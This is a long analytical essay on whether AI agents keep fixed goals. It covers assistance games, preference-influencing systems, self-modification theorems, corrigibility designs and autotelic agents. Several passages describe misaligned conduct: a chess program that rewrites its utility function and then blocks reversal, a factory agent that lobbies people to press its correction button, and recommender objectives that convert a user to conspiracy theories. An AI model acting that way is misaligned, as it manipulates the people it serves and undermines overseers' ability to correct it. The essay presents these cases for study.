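Much recent research sets up the problem so that the learner can't influence the right answer. In an assistance game, a human and an artificial assistant share a reward function whose details only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws these details from a predefined distribution before the game begins, in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant's beliefs about the goal may still be wrong. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what the assistant learns from a human action depends on the human's whole policy. A person reaching for a long block is evidence about what she wants to build only if she would have been less likely to reach for it with another design in mind.

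*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that, like the workshop robot, decides whether a question is worth the burden on the user. It estimates how much an answer would improve its actions, subtracts that burden, and compares the result with acting at once. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a system trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task, when users could easily correct it afterwards, it often estimated that asking first had no benefit.

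The users in these experiments were language models, each prompted with an intent, so there was always a fixed answer to check the assistant's guess against. The results show that weighing the value of a question helps when such an answer exists, but they can't show that real users have one. The assistant also approximates Bayes' rule by having a language model propose possible intents and score them. These scores may not average out as Bayes' rule requires, so the assistant could in principle favour some questions because of the answers they tend to produce.

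With real people, a learner may influence the evidence about the goal, the goal itself or both. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines whether showing people a statistic about each of two segments of behaviour affects which one they say they prefer, while the true reward function stays fixed. Their statements may then become better or worse evidence, but they remain evidence about the same reward function. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) used a purpose-built language model and found that when annotators compare a model's own outputs, the reward learned from their choices can favour a trait they don't care about. However, the trait also spread under outside reward models without this bias.

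The agent's influence on the answer is harder to deal with. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that an agent could do better by continually updating its reward function as it interacts with its designer than by using one specified in advance. But Armstrong and colleagues expect that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. An agent that keeps consulting its designer also has more opportunities to change what she wants.

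*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that a system can shape the preferences and beliefs it learns from. It therefore targets a person's true well-being over the whole course of events, which nobody can observe directly, and limits how far the system may shift her preferences. If there is a fact about which course of events would be better for her, the system can learn about it even while her preferences change. If well-being partly consists in getting what she comes to want, changing her wants changes how well each course of events satisfies them. The function that scores whole courses of events can still be fixed, like U\*, but the system could raise the score by giving her wants that are easy to satisfy.

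London and Mohseni consider an agent that learns about its values by reflection. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange. On reflection, the arborist realises that he wants the seeds and the baker that she wants the rind, so both can gain from sharing. London and Mohseni prove that, under quite general conditions, an agent can expect to benefit from refining its values. They require that the agent can't expect the refinement to change its preferences in any particular direction. This condition resembles unriggability, which the chess example shows isn't enough to ensure discovery. But their model also assumes that the agent has a complete set of preferences over every possible description of the options, however detailed, and at first considers only the coarse descriptions. Given this assumption, the agent finds out about fixed preferences when it reflects.

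### What the evidence must be about

"It was learning its real goal" is therefore a substantive claim only if the agent's evidence is about something its own choices don't determine. The robot that asks the clerk meets this condition, because whether the owner wants spoons or a chair doesn't depend on what the robot does. Its goal was always "make what the owner wants", and it achieves that goal by making a chair. The robot that writes its own orders also maximises a fixed function, but it isn't learning what would maximise that function or what anyone else requires of it.

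How we specify the goal affects whether the condition holds. If the right goal is what the owner wanted this morning, the robot can't change it by persuading her at lunch to want spoons, but if the right goal is whatever she wants this evening, persuading her can change it, just as writing in the book did.

To show that an agent discovered something, we need to be able to say what it discovered without consulting its rule for learning. We can do this for the robot by telephoning the owner, but in the child's case we had to work out the feature of the environment from the learning process itself. So a defender can't use the partial converse to show that every unriggable learner meets the condition, even though we can always find some feature for its evidence to be about.

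The example of the disagreeing parents also suggests a test for cases where there is nobody to telephone. A learning process is influenceable if two ways of inquiring, in the same circumstances, would make the agent certain of different goals. Suppose the student spends a month in a law office and becomes certain that she wants to practise law. She may have discovered something that was already true of her, such as how much she minds when nobody speaks for a patient. But if a month in a school would have made her equally certain about teaching, then at least one of these months would have given her a new goal rather than revealed one she already had.

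## What if the standard for choosing goals changes?

If the standard by which an agent chooses its goals changes, a fixed utility function over outcomes may no longer fit its choices, as happened when the concerts changed the musician's tastes. According to a well-known argument, a rational agent would not let its final goal change, whatever else it learned. It judges every action by its current final goal, including the action of changing that goal. If it gave up the goal, it would stop working towards it and would achieve less of it.

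Totschnig finds this argument in the work of Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. If it applied to every agent, any goal an agent adopted later would be a sub-goal of the one it started with. But the argument is about an agent that already judges everything by one final goal. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* points out that the argument doesn't explain why an agent would come to have this structure.

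Totschnig reports that when critics object that people sometimes reorient their whole lives, defenders of the argument answer that evolution left us with a jumble of instincts and social influences instead of a well-defined final goal. This answer lets them keep the argument about machines, but they give up the claim that people like the student and the musician have fixed goals.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

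Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. With each action in their model, the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function or policy it will use from the next step on. It can leave itself unchanged by choosing the one it already has.

Whether the agent changes itself depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

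| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that it expects to follow | Attitude to changing its utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Adopts one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will have then | Avoids any change that lowers its current utility |

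Suppose the musician has the violin and her original scores, $20 for the violin and $10 for the guitar, when someone offers her free tickets to the concerts. As before, the concerts would raise her score for the guitar to $30, and she would then pay $5 to swap. Assume that she gets no pleasure from the concerts themselves. If she is hedonistic, she compares 30 − 5 = 25 with 20 and goes. If she is realistic, she scores the guitar at its present $10, so she compares 10 − 5 = 5 with 20 and stays at home. If she is ignorant, she assumes that she will keep her present tastes and the violin. She expects 20 either way, so she may or may not go.

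A hedonistic agent would do even better by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program makes the replacement and then only has to stop anyone from reversing it. A realistic program leaves its utility function alone, because after the replacement it would no longer try to win and would win fewer games.

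By the theorem about realistic agents, if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later installs also chooses optimally by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that no optimal policy makes a harmful modification.

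The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that two histories have the same utility if they differ only in which utility functions the agent installed. Without the second assumption, a utility function could assign 1 to histories in which the agent installs a new goal on Tuesday and 0 to all others, and an agent that maximised it would change its goal on Tuesday. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier result that, for any policy, there is a utility function on histories that fits it.

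It also doesn't imply that a rational agent stops learning. Q-learning updates a program's estimates of how good each action is, but Everitt and colleagues note that the program still follows a single policy on histories, so it doesn't modify itself in their sense. But if designers make a realistic agent learn values by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Dewey's value learner avoids this problem because its effective utility never changes.

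### What it means when an agent accepts a change

An agent with a fixed utility function over outcomes will therefore prevent a foreseen change to its goal if it can easily do so, unless it gets enough in return for allowing the change. With the numbers above, a realistic musician would go to the concerts only if she expected at least $15 worth of pleasure from them. If she knew how they would affect her tastes, expected less pleasure than that and went anyway, she wasn't maximising a fixed utility function over her instrument, her money and her enjoyment.

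If she didn't foresee the effect of the concerts, her going to them is much weaker evidence. She may have been maximising one function before the concerts and lost it by accident. Her later trades still show that this function doesn't fit her whole life, but they don't show whether she would have protected it.

An agent with a fixed utility function can also accept a change if the function takes that change into account. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 for each one after that. An electric car always earns 1. The agent switches to electric cars when people press the button, but if it can, it first diverts some production capacity into lobbying them to press it later.

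If an electric car earns 2 after the button is pressed, the agent loses nothing when people press it and has no reason to lobby. In Holtman's design, the agent calculates this kind of compensation when the button is pressed. It then accepts the new goal while still maximising the same function, because that function also depends on whether the button has been pressed. An agent that accepts a correction therefore can't have a fixed utility function over cars alone, but it may have one over cars and button presses.

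### Changing tastes and the potential addict

Economists studied changing goals long before anyone applied the question to machines. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) models a consumer who has a separate utility function for each period. For example, suppose the consumer can have $10 tomorrow or $15 the day after. She gives full weight to money she gets today, 0.5 to money one day away and 0.4 to money two days away. Today the $15 is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 to her and the $10 only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she plans to wait. Tomorrow the $10 will be worth 10 and the $15 only 7.5, so she will take the $10.

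If the weights fell by the same proportion each day, as in 1, 0.5 and 0.25, she would make the same choice on both days. Her actual formula for turning delays into weights stays the same, but with it she ranks the same two payments differently on different days. This fixed formula is part of how she chooses, but it is not a fixed utility function over outcomes.

The economist Peter Hammond gave a starker example in 1976. A man is deciding whether to try a drug. He would most like to enjoy it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to take it, and his last is to become addicted. But if he takes the drug, his tastes will change, and he will then prefer going on to stopping. What he does depends on how he deals with this:

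| Chooser | What he does | Outcome | Rank by his original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the drug, expecting to stop, and then goes on | Addiction | Worst |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that he would go on, so never starts | Abstinence | Second |
| Resolute | Takes the drug, planning to stop, and keeps to the plan | Brief use | Best |

No fixed utility function over outcomes fits the naive chooser, as we can show by varying his options. First, suppose the drug is so strong that nobody who takes it can stop. His options are then abstinence and addiction, and he pays $5 to avoid the drug. Next, suppose stopping is possible, and someone offers him $5 never to start. He declines because he expects to stop and prefers brief use to abstinence plus $5. Finally, once he has taken the drug, he could stop at no cost but keeps using it, choosing addiction over brief use.

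Let u(outcome, money) be his utility, where money is what he gains or loses. The three choices require

u(abstinence, −5) ≥ u(addiction, 0),

u(brief use, 0) ≥ u(abstinence, +5),

u(addiction, 0) ≥ u(brief use, 0).

Together they imply u(abstinence, −5) ≥ u(abstinence, +5). If he always prefers more money to less, no such function exists.

A defender might blame a mistaken belief, since the man wrongly expected to stop. The second inequality already allows for this because it treats his refusal of the $5 as a choice of brief use, not addiction. The mistake explains why he started taking the drug but not why he continued, because by then he knew what he was choosing. The defender could also assign different utilities to an addiction the man could have escaped and one he couldn't. But then utility would depend on the options he passed up as well as on what happened.

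The sophisticated chooser's first decision does fit his original tastes, as long as we treat his later self as a fact about the world, like the weather. He corresponds to the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, and the naive chooser corresponds to their ignorant agent. But if a hospital gave the sophisticated chooser the drug as a painkiller, he too would keep taking it, so his original utility function doesn't fit everything he would do.

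The resolute chooser's decisions in Hammond's example all fit his original ranking, even though his tastes changed as much as the other men's. An observer who saw only his decisions might conclude that his tastes had stayed the same. The hospital case could reveal the change, because if he became addicted before making any plan, he would have no plan to keep to and might keep taking the drug.

Some economists describe addiction with a single utility function in which a drug is worth more to someone who has taken more of it before. This fits a person who knows the drug will affect him this way and is content to keep taking it. He has no reason to limit his future choices, because he never disagrees with his later self about what to do. But a sophisticated chooser, who expects his later self to want to continue, may pay for a medicine that makes the drug unpleasant after the first week, so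 that he can enjoy the drug and then stop. People who pay for restrictions like this are hard to describe with the single function.

### Serving a person whose tastes change

If a machine can change the preferences of the person it serves, its designers have to decide which preferences it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has states, actions and probabilities of moving between states. It also has a set of cognitive states θ, which cover the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

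In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, even for a future self who believes the theories. If the system exposes him anyway, he comes to believe them and wants his future self to always see them, even if that self stops believing. The first exposure is worth −100 under the original Bob's reward function, and each later one is worth 100 under the believer's, so no policy is best by both.

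Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he won't try to become one without encouragement. If an assistant encourages him and he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give the machine:

| Objective | How it judges what the machine does | Where it fails |
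|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the reward function the person has at each step | Makes it worthwhile to convert Bob |
| Final reward | By the one the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays off even in a single step |
| Initial reward | By the one the person had at the start | Keeps a believing Bob as he is, and pushes Derek into a life he will hate |
| Natural shifts | By those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond this, and still pushes Derek |
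| Constrained real-time reward | By the current one, while requiring preferences to develop as they would without the machine | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the current one, looking one step ahead | Can still influence people, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one that the designers consider correct | Requires them to decide which one is correct, and can still lead the person away from it |
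| ParetoUD | Requires that every reward function the person could come to have rates the policy at least as high as inaction, and looks for an efficient policy among these | May leave only inaction |

Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which influence permanently changes the person's reward function. They prove that if the long-run average real-time reward after this change is higher than any the machine could get without influence, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person. Planning only a short way ahead can also encourage influence. A system that looks one step ahead may show people clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust in its recommendations that they will lose afterwards.

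The musician's trades became easier to describe once we added her scores to the state. We can also add Bob's θ to the state, but as Carroll and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle which θ we should use to judge the outcome. The rest of the mathematics may not settle it either. Suppose the same numbers described a man who dreads exercise but would come to love it. Many people would then think the influence was good for him.

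Neither of these objectives gives a defender of the fixed-goal claim a goal that matches what Bob wants both before and after his conversion. If Bob had always wanted the highest total of real-time rewards, he would have welcomed the conspiracy theories, since three exposures give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, but he objected to them before his conversion. If he had always wanted the highest total by his initial reward function, he would still object after his conversion, but by then he wants more of them.

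*Constructive Alignment* permits limited shifts in preferences. This is a middle position between allowing free influence on preferences and the constrained objective, which allows none. Designers who adopt it still need a standard for how large a shift is acceptable.

The machine's own aims may change too. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* suggests that if advanced systems' aims change fundamentally during their lifetime, designers should design a "meta-function" that guides the aims towards an equilibrium in which the system behaves well, rather than try to specify the right aims in advance. The meta-function would be a fixed part of such a system and would determine which aims the system ends up with. But the system needn't pursue any of its aims *in order to* reach the equilibrium, just as the musician didn't swap instruments in order to follow her rule for swapping.

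### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Totschnig's first objection to the goal-preservation argument is that what a goal means depends on how the agent understands the world. He takes an example from Steve Petersen about Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes as many paper clips as possible. The machine might be able to use up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, to make more of these objects. But if it decides that the objects would then no longer be paper clips, it has a reason not to convert everything into them.

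Petersen suggests that a more technical description, such as one that specifies the alloy, shape and size, might avoid the problem. Totschnig doubts this, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If the theories behind such terms turn out to be wrong, the agent will have to reinterpret the goal or give it up, as someone today would have to if their instructions mentioned phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

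Defenders can reply that the goal is nominally the same, since it is still "make as many paper clips as possible". What this leaves fixed depends on how an agent carries its utility function over to a new model of the world. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Its utility function assigns numbers to the four old cells, so the agent needs a way to match the new cells with the old ones.

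De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction between the old and new models, that let each model be used in place of the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict the effect of a move in the new corridor. It translates its position into the old model, predicts the move there, and translates the result back. The maps are good if this gives nearly the same prediction as the new model, and if the two models' predictions of what the agent will see also match. In the best pair that de Blanc's program found, the right end of the new corridor corresponds to the right end of the old one. The agent's utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would expect.

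The answer is less obvious if the goal was to stand in the second cell from the left. In the same pair of maps, the new middle cell corresponds to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each. The agent would now assign 1 to the second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. There was no middle cell before, so the old goal didn't imply that it was worth half as much. The 0.5 comes from the translation method, which de Blanc calls ad hoc. His program also found several pairs of maps that no small adjustment could improve, and a different pair could have given a different figure.

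A goal's utility function may change even if its wording stays the same. "Stand in the second cell" was first represented by a function on four cells and then by one on five, and the wording alone doesn't determine the second function. Two agents could start with the same wording and function, translate them differently, and end up with different preferences.

We can keep the function fixed by defining it on the agent's observations, which the agent can describe in the same way under any model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, not the signals an agent receives. We can also count the method of translation as part of the goal. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. The agent would then have one fixed function across these models, and we could use it to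 predict what the agent would do on discovering a fifth cell. If we instead choose the translation after seeing where the agent goes, we can still say it had the same goal throughout, but we couldn't have used that goal to predict anything.

Totschnig says that an agent that reinterprets its goal is, for practical purposes, choosing its own goal, because nobody can predict how it will come to understand the words. But unpredictability doesn't show that the agent has no fixed goal. People may be unable to predict a chess program's next move even though its goal is always to win. To tell whether the paper clip machine's goal is fixed, we would need to know whether there was a right answer about what counts as a paper clip before the machine considered the question, as there was about what the robot's owner wanted.

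### Does understanding a goal change it?

Totschnig's second objection, discussed earlier with the regress argument, concerns a goal's validity. He argues that an agent which understands what goals are may drop a goal if no value it recognises supports it.

A defender can accept that the agent would understand what goals are but deny that it would care whether any value supports its goals. A realistic chess program might know everything philosophers have written about the value of games. It would still judge the action "give up chess because nothing supports it" by how many games it would win afterwards. Totschnig's conclusion follows only if the agent is disposed to act on what it learns about values. He may be right that some agents are, but that depends on how they work, not on their intelligence alone.

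The forum post *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* predicts that highly capable systems built on language models would reason about their goals by default, although careful countermeasures could delay this. Even if they do, their conclusions might not change what they pursue.

Dennis criticises the goal-preservation argument for a different reason in her reply to Totschnig. To avoid every action that would change its utility function, an agent needs a perfect model of what its actions will do. No agent has one, so an agent may change its function by mistake.

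It may also do so deliberately, because calculating the best action is often too difficult or too slow. Dennis mentions agents that accept any action with high enough utility, that give up some expected utility to avoid risk, or that put certain rules before any amount of reward. Suppose the musician accepts the first plan worth at least $4 to her. Going to the concerts is worth $5 by her current tastes, so she may go, even though she knows that staying at home is worth $20.

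Dennis acknowledges that these methods could be seen as approximately maximising a more complicated utility function. But an agent that maximised that function exactly would protect it, whereas this agent gives it up, so the approximation would fail on the behaviour that matters for the fixed-goal claim.

On the other hand, Dennis doubts that an agent needs to change its utility function to be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine with a hierarchy of functions. It makes paper clips until it judges that there are enough, and then a higher function, serving humanity, selects something else for it to make. Many people would call this machine autonomous, although its top function never changes. If the machine actually uses that function to choose and drop its other goals, it clearly fits the fixed-goal claim on the mechanistic reading. In that case, she and Totschnig disagree about what to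 call autonomy, not about whether the machine has a fixed goal.

### Settling on one goal

An agent whose goals keep changing may have a reason to stop the changes. Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compares such an agent to a group of agents who fight over the same resources. He imagines a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and wants very different things in each form. Each self would like to control the other, so the human may try to chain the werewolf up or find a cure. Both selves agree that a stable goal would be best, but each wants that goal to be her own.

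The human and the werewolf could instead agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Suppose the human wants a lamp on and the werewolf wants it off. Each gets 10 points of utility if the lamp is always as she likes it, and 5 if it is that way half the time. If they keep undoing each other's work, each gets 5 but loses 3 to the struggle, for a net of 2. If they agree to put the lamp on a timer that splits the time evenly, each keeps all 5. Bensinger expects capable agents to notice gains like this and to become more stable as a result.

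*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* disputes the assumption that an agent with a fixed goal would emerge. It points out that humans became far more capable than other apes without having a fixed goal that directs everything else. In a later review of the post, another writer calls the pull towards a fixed goal tiny, if it exists at all, compared with the effect of the data and procedures used in training. An agent with unstable goals might also fear that it would specify a compromise between them badly, and that a powerful successor would then pursue the mistake without limit.

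The selves may also fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. *Agents can get stuck in self-distrusting equilibria* treats an agent at different times as a series of players, each with its own utility function. The human has little reason to install the timer if she expects the werewolf to smash it, and the werewolf has little reason to leave it alone if she expects the human to override it at dawn. The struggle continues even though both may be right about each other.

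The comparison with a group works best for the werewolf because both selves keep coming back, so each can reward or punish the other. The musician's tastes changed only once. After the concerts, her earlier self couldn't return to enforce a bargain, and her later self had nothing to gain from keeping one. Her earlier self could have bound her later self, for example by giving the violin to a museum that would lend it only to her, but only if she had foreseen the change.

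Even a successful bargain may not produce a single utility function that averages the two selves' utilities. Suppose they have to divide ten nights in the house, and each night is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Maximising a weighted average of their utilities means giving all ten nights to the self with the greater weight. If the weights are equal, five nights each is no better than any other division. The selves could toss a coin for all ten nights, which is worth 5 to each on average. Or, if each extra night were worth less than the one before, an equally weighted average would favour an even split. But they could also agree to take turns without adopting a common utility function.

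Until they agree, the selves are more like two people in a market than like one agent with a goal. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* describes two traders who both want peppers and mushrooms. One trader's utility function gives peppers twice as much weight as mushrooms, and the other's does the reverse. If they have twelve of each between them, a mushroom is worth about half a pepper when the trader who favours peppers owns nearly everything, and about two peppers when the other does.

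Now a visitor offers to trade peppers and mushrooms one for one. In the first case the traders give up mushrooms for peppers, and in the second they give up peppers for mushrooms. They start with the same total stock both times, so no utility function on the total fits both trades. We have to know who owns what to predict the trade, just as we have to know whether the moon is full to predict whether the woman will turn on the lamp.

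Bensinger's argument can't show that an agent had one goal before it settled, because the argument assumes the agent had several goals to reconcile. The terms of the compromise also depend on how much power each self had. If the moon had been full every other night, the werewolf could have bargained for more hours of darkness. Once the agreement is in place, the woman may protect it as a realistic agent protects its utility function, and someone who met her only then might think she had always wanted the lamp on a timer.

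## Do machines that set their own goals contain a fixed goal?

Some machines that set their own goals choose them using a fixed score that their designers built in. For others, the only fixed criterion is part of the process that trained them. On the mechanistic reading, a fixed goal must stay constant, and the machine must represent it as a goal and use it to select its other goals. Constancy alone is not enough, because a machine's wiring also stays constant.

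### Agents that practise their own goals

In reinforcement learning, engineers usually define the goals in advance. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that generate their own goals. It calls these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". For example, a robot arm might pick a target position for a block on a table, try to push the block there, check whether it succeeded and then pick another target.

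Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as the target's coordinates. R is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress, for example by how close the block is to the target. The arm's policy takes z as an input, so the arm moves differently for different goals even when the blocks are in the same places. The definition follows one from psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of something in the future that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding.

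A constant reward function alone doesn't meet this definition. Some agents are rewarded for novelty or surprise rather than for reaching targets. An arm rewarded whenever something unexpected happens may always have the same reward function, but Colas and colleagues don't count it as representing goals because its policy doesn't take z as input.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent with thousands of possible goals has to decide which to practise. It wastes time on goals it has already mastered and on goals that are still far too hard. One solution is to practise whatever it is currently getting better at. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built an agent of this kind, which works in a text-based world:

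1. A language model receives a goal in words and chooses actions. It earns 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 otherwise, and it learns from this reward.
2. A second copy of the model learns to predict C(g), the probability that the agent would achieve a goal g, from recent successes and failures.
3. The system keeps earlier versions of this predictor and compares the current one with the one from N updates ago. The difference is the absolute learning progress on the goal:

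   ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

4. The system picks the next goal with a probability proportional to its ALP. It also makes some choices completely at random, and their share falls from 100% to 20% during training.

Suppose there are four goals and the random share has reached 20%:

| Goal | C earlier | C now | ALP | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a cup | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
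| Boil an egg | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Bake bread | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Make a soufflé | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The agent mostly boils eggs, but it sometimes returns to bread because its baking is getting worse. Once it can boil eggs reliably, the ALP for that task falls to 0 and the agent moves on.

Gaven and colleagues report that their agent mastered every goal in their test world, while agents with older ways of estimating progress did so only if experts had first sorted the goals into groups. They attribute this to the language model's ability to recognize which goals are similar. If practice at boiling eggs also helps the agent boil potatoes, the predictor can raise its estimates for both without testing the agent on potatoes.

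This design supports the mechanistic reading well. The system uses a fixed formula to calculate ALP for each goal, and the results determine which goal it adopts. But it is less clear that the agent boils eggs *for the sake of* learning progress, because the part of the system that acts pursues whatever goal it receives. While the agent is cooking, its reward depends only on the egg, not on whether it has improved.

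The selector draws a goal at random, based only on how much each estimate has changed. Even this part of the system isn't maximizing its score. If it were, the best plan might be to learn to boil eggs, forget how, and learn again, because ALP counts forgetting as much as learning. The system doesn't search for such a plan, just as the musician didn't try to make her tastes change back and forth.

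The score also differs from what the designers want, which is a high average success rate across all goals. An agent that always succeeds at every goal has the best possible average, but its learning progress is 0 on all of them.

In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) object that agents with internal rewards for curiosity or learning progress still maximise a single number, and that this number is tied to their current environment. They propose rewarding an agent for the state of its own knowledge instead. One part of the agent, the curator, would maintain a library, such as a set of small programs for writing melodies. The curator's reward would be the library's "representational empowerment", which measures how many distinct and predictable changes the agent could make to it. If four possible edits reliably lead to four different libraries, the empowerment is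 2 bits. If the edits make no difference to the result, it is 0.

Zhou and colleagues offer this as a perspective, with a worked example but no experiments. If someone built the curator as they describe, it would fit the mechanistic reading better than the agent that boils eggs does, because it would choose its edits to raise one fixed score. Moving the reward from the environment to the agent's own knowledge changes what the fixed goal is about but doesn't remove that goal.

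### Rewards that a training process discovers

Designers can also let a training process find the internal reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) does this with two nested loops. Each simulated lifetime starts with a new task and a random policy. As the agent acts, the inner loop updates the policy to earn more of an internal reward. The outer loop calculates how changes to the internal reward would affect what the policy learns, then adjusts that reward so that the agent does better at its tasks over a lifetime.

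Suppose the outer loop scores foragers by how much food they gather in a season, in valleys where a tree stays bare for months after a forager picks it. It might select an internal reward of 1 for each tree a forager visits for the first time. If we then stop the outer loop and move a trained forager to a valley where one tree refills every night and the others are always bare, it may walk from one bare tree to the next, earning its full internal reward but gathering no food.

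The outer loop of training used food as its fixed criterion throughout. The internal reward for new trees served the designers' purpose of getting foragers that find food, but the forager didn't adopt the reward for that purpose and need not represent the total yield of food. It need not represent the internal reward either, since training could have left it with a habit of walking on.

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves a population of pairs, each made up of a reward, written as a short computer program, and a policy trained on it. The system tests every policy under every reward. A pair survives only if its policy scores highest under its reward and also beats a policy that acts at random. One language model, the Planner, proposes new directions based on the survivors and how varied they are. Another, the Mutator, writes new reward programs to match. The system trains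 new policies on these programs and leaves surviving policies unchanged.

In one simulation, the Planner specified a coordinated backward gallop, and runs across four environments also produced policies for crawling, leaping and card sorting. Bolouri and colleagues measured how differently the final policies perform and report an average of 0.38, against 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 when the language model wrote each reward independently. They caution that each method's score depends on the rewards it produced, so the scores don't share a common scale. A test on ten new card tasks avoids this problem. With 10,000 practice episodes, a controller that switched between 15 evolved policies beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in 62% of comparisons. The figures for the other two methods were 53% and 47%. The experiments used only three random seeds.

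The survival rule stays fixed while the rewards change, but no policy represents that rule or uses it to make choices. A policy trained to gallop backwards keeps that reward for as long as it survives, so goals change only from one generation to the next. If anything in the system sets goals, it is the Planner, which sets them for the policies. The Planner is a language model, so whether it has a fixed goal of its own is a question about language models.

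### Language models that choose their own tasks

A language model can revise its goals and still serve a fixed one if somebody gives it a task. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own tests for office work. If its task is to produce a weekly report, it might write a test that recalculates the completion rate from the source data, which would catch an error such as reporting 92% when the data give 78%. The system keeps its tests fixed while it improves the report, so that it can't change the standard to fit the work, and revises them only between rounds.

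The benchmarks have their own graders, whose scores the system never receives. On two sets of tasks, the system's tests agreed with the graders' ranking, or at least didn't reverse it, for 82.3% and 80.5% of the pairs of outputs compared. The share of tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one set and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the other. The tests change, but they are attempts to work out what the same task requires. The fixed-goal claim is true of this system in the same way that it is true of the workshop robot that asks what its owner wants.

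In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the ability to run code, read and write files, and keep notes between runs. They also instructed it to be curious and to explore its surroundings. If the user doesn't provide a task, the model proposes one, attempts it and stores a summary.

Over several runs without user input, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same task again. It explored its files only if the instructions encouraged this, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run, but it didn't save the request and soon lost it.

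Nachkov and colleagues report these results only qualitatively, without counting how often each behavior occurred or comparing the agent with another. But their observations don't fit the idea that curiosity is the agent's fixed goal. The instruction to be curious is constant and the agent can read it, yet a curious agent would have little reason to write another program that tests for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues suggest instead that the model proposes tasks that are common in its training data.

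Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, studied more capable models for longer. They point out that earlier agents that chose their own goals still relied on a signal or generator designed by engineers, such as novelty or learning progress, to define what counts as development. To see what an agent does without one, they gave a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The assistant received no task and no score. Every hour, its session restarted and the objects returned to their places, but it kept its notes.

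Thirteen of these agents, called Eko, ran for thirty hours each. They climbed hills, built towers, tested the island's physics and invented versions of bowling and basketball. They all started from the same point but developed different habits. Eight reached the island's highest point. Another never climbed any platform, and drew a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, choosing shapes that weren't yet on its list. One agent logged a record of fifty juggling catches, then detected that the cubes had never really left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

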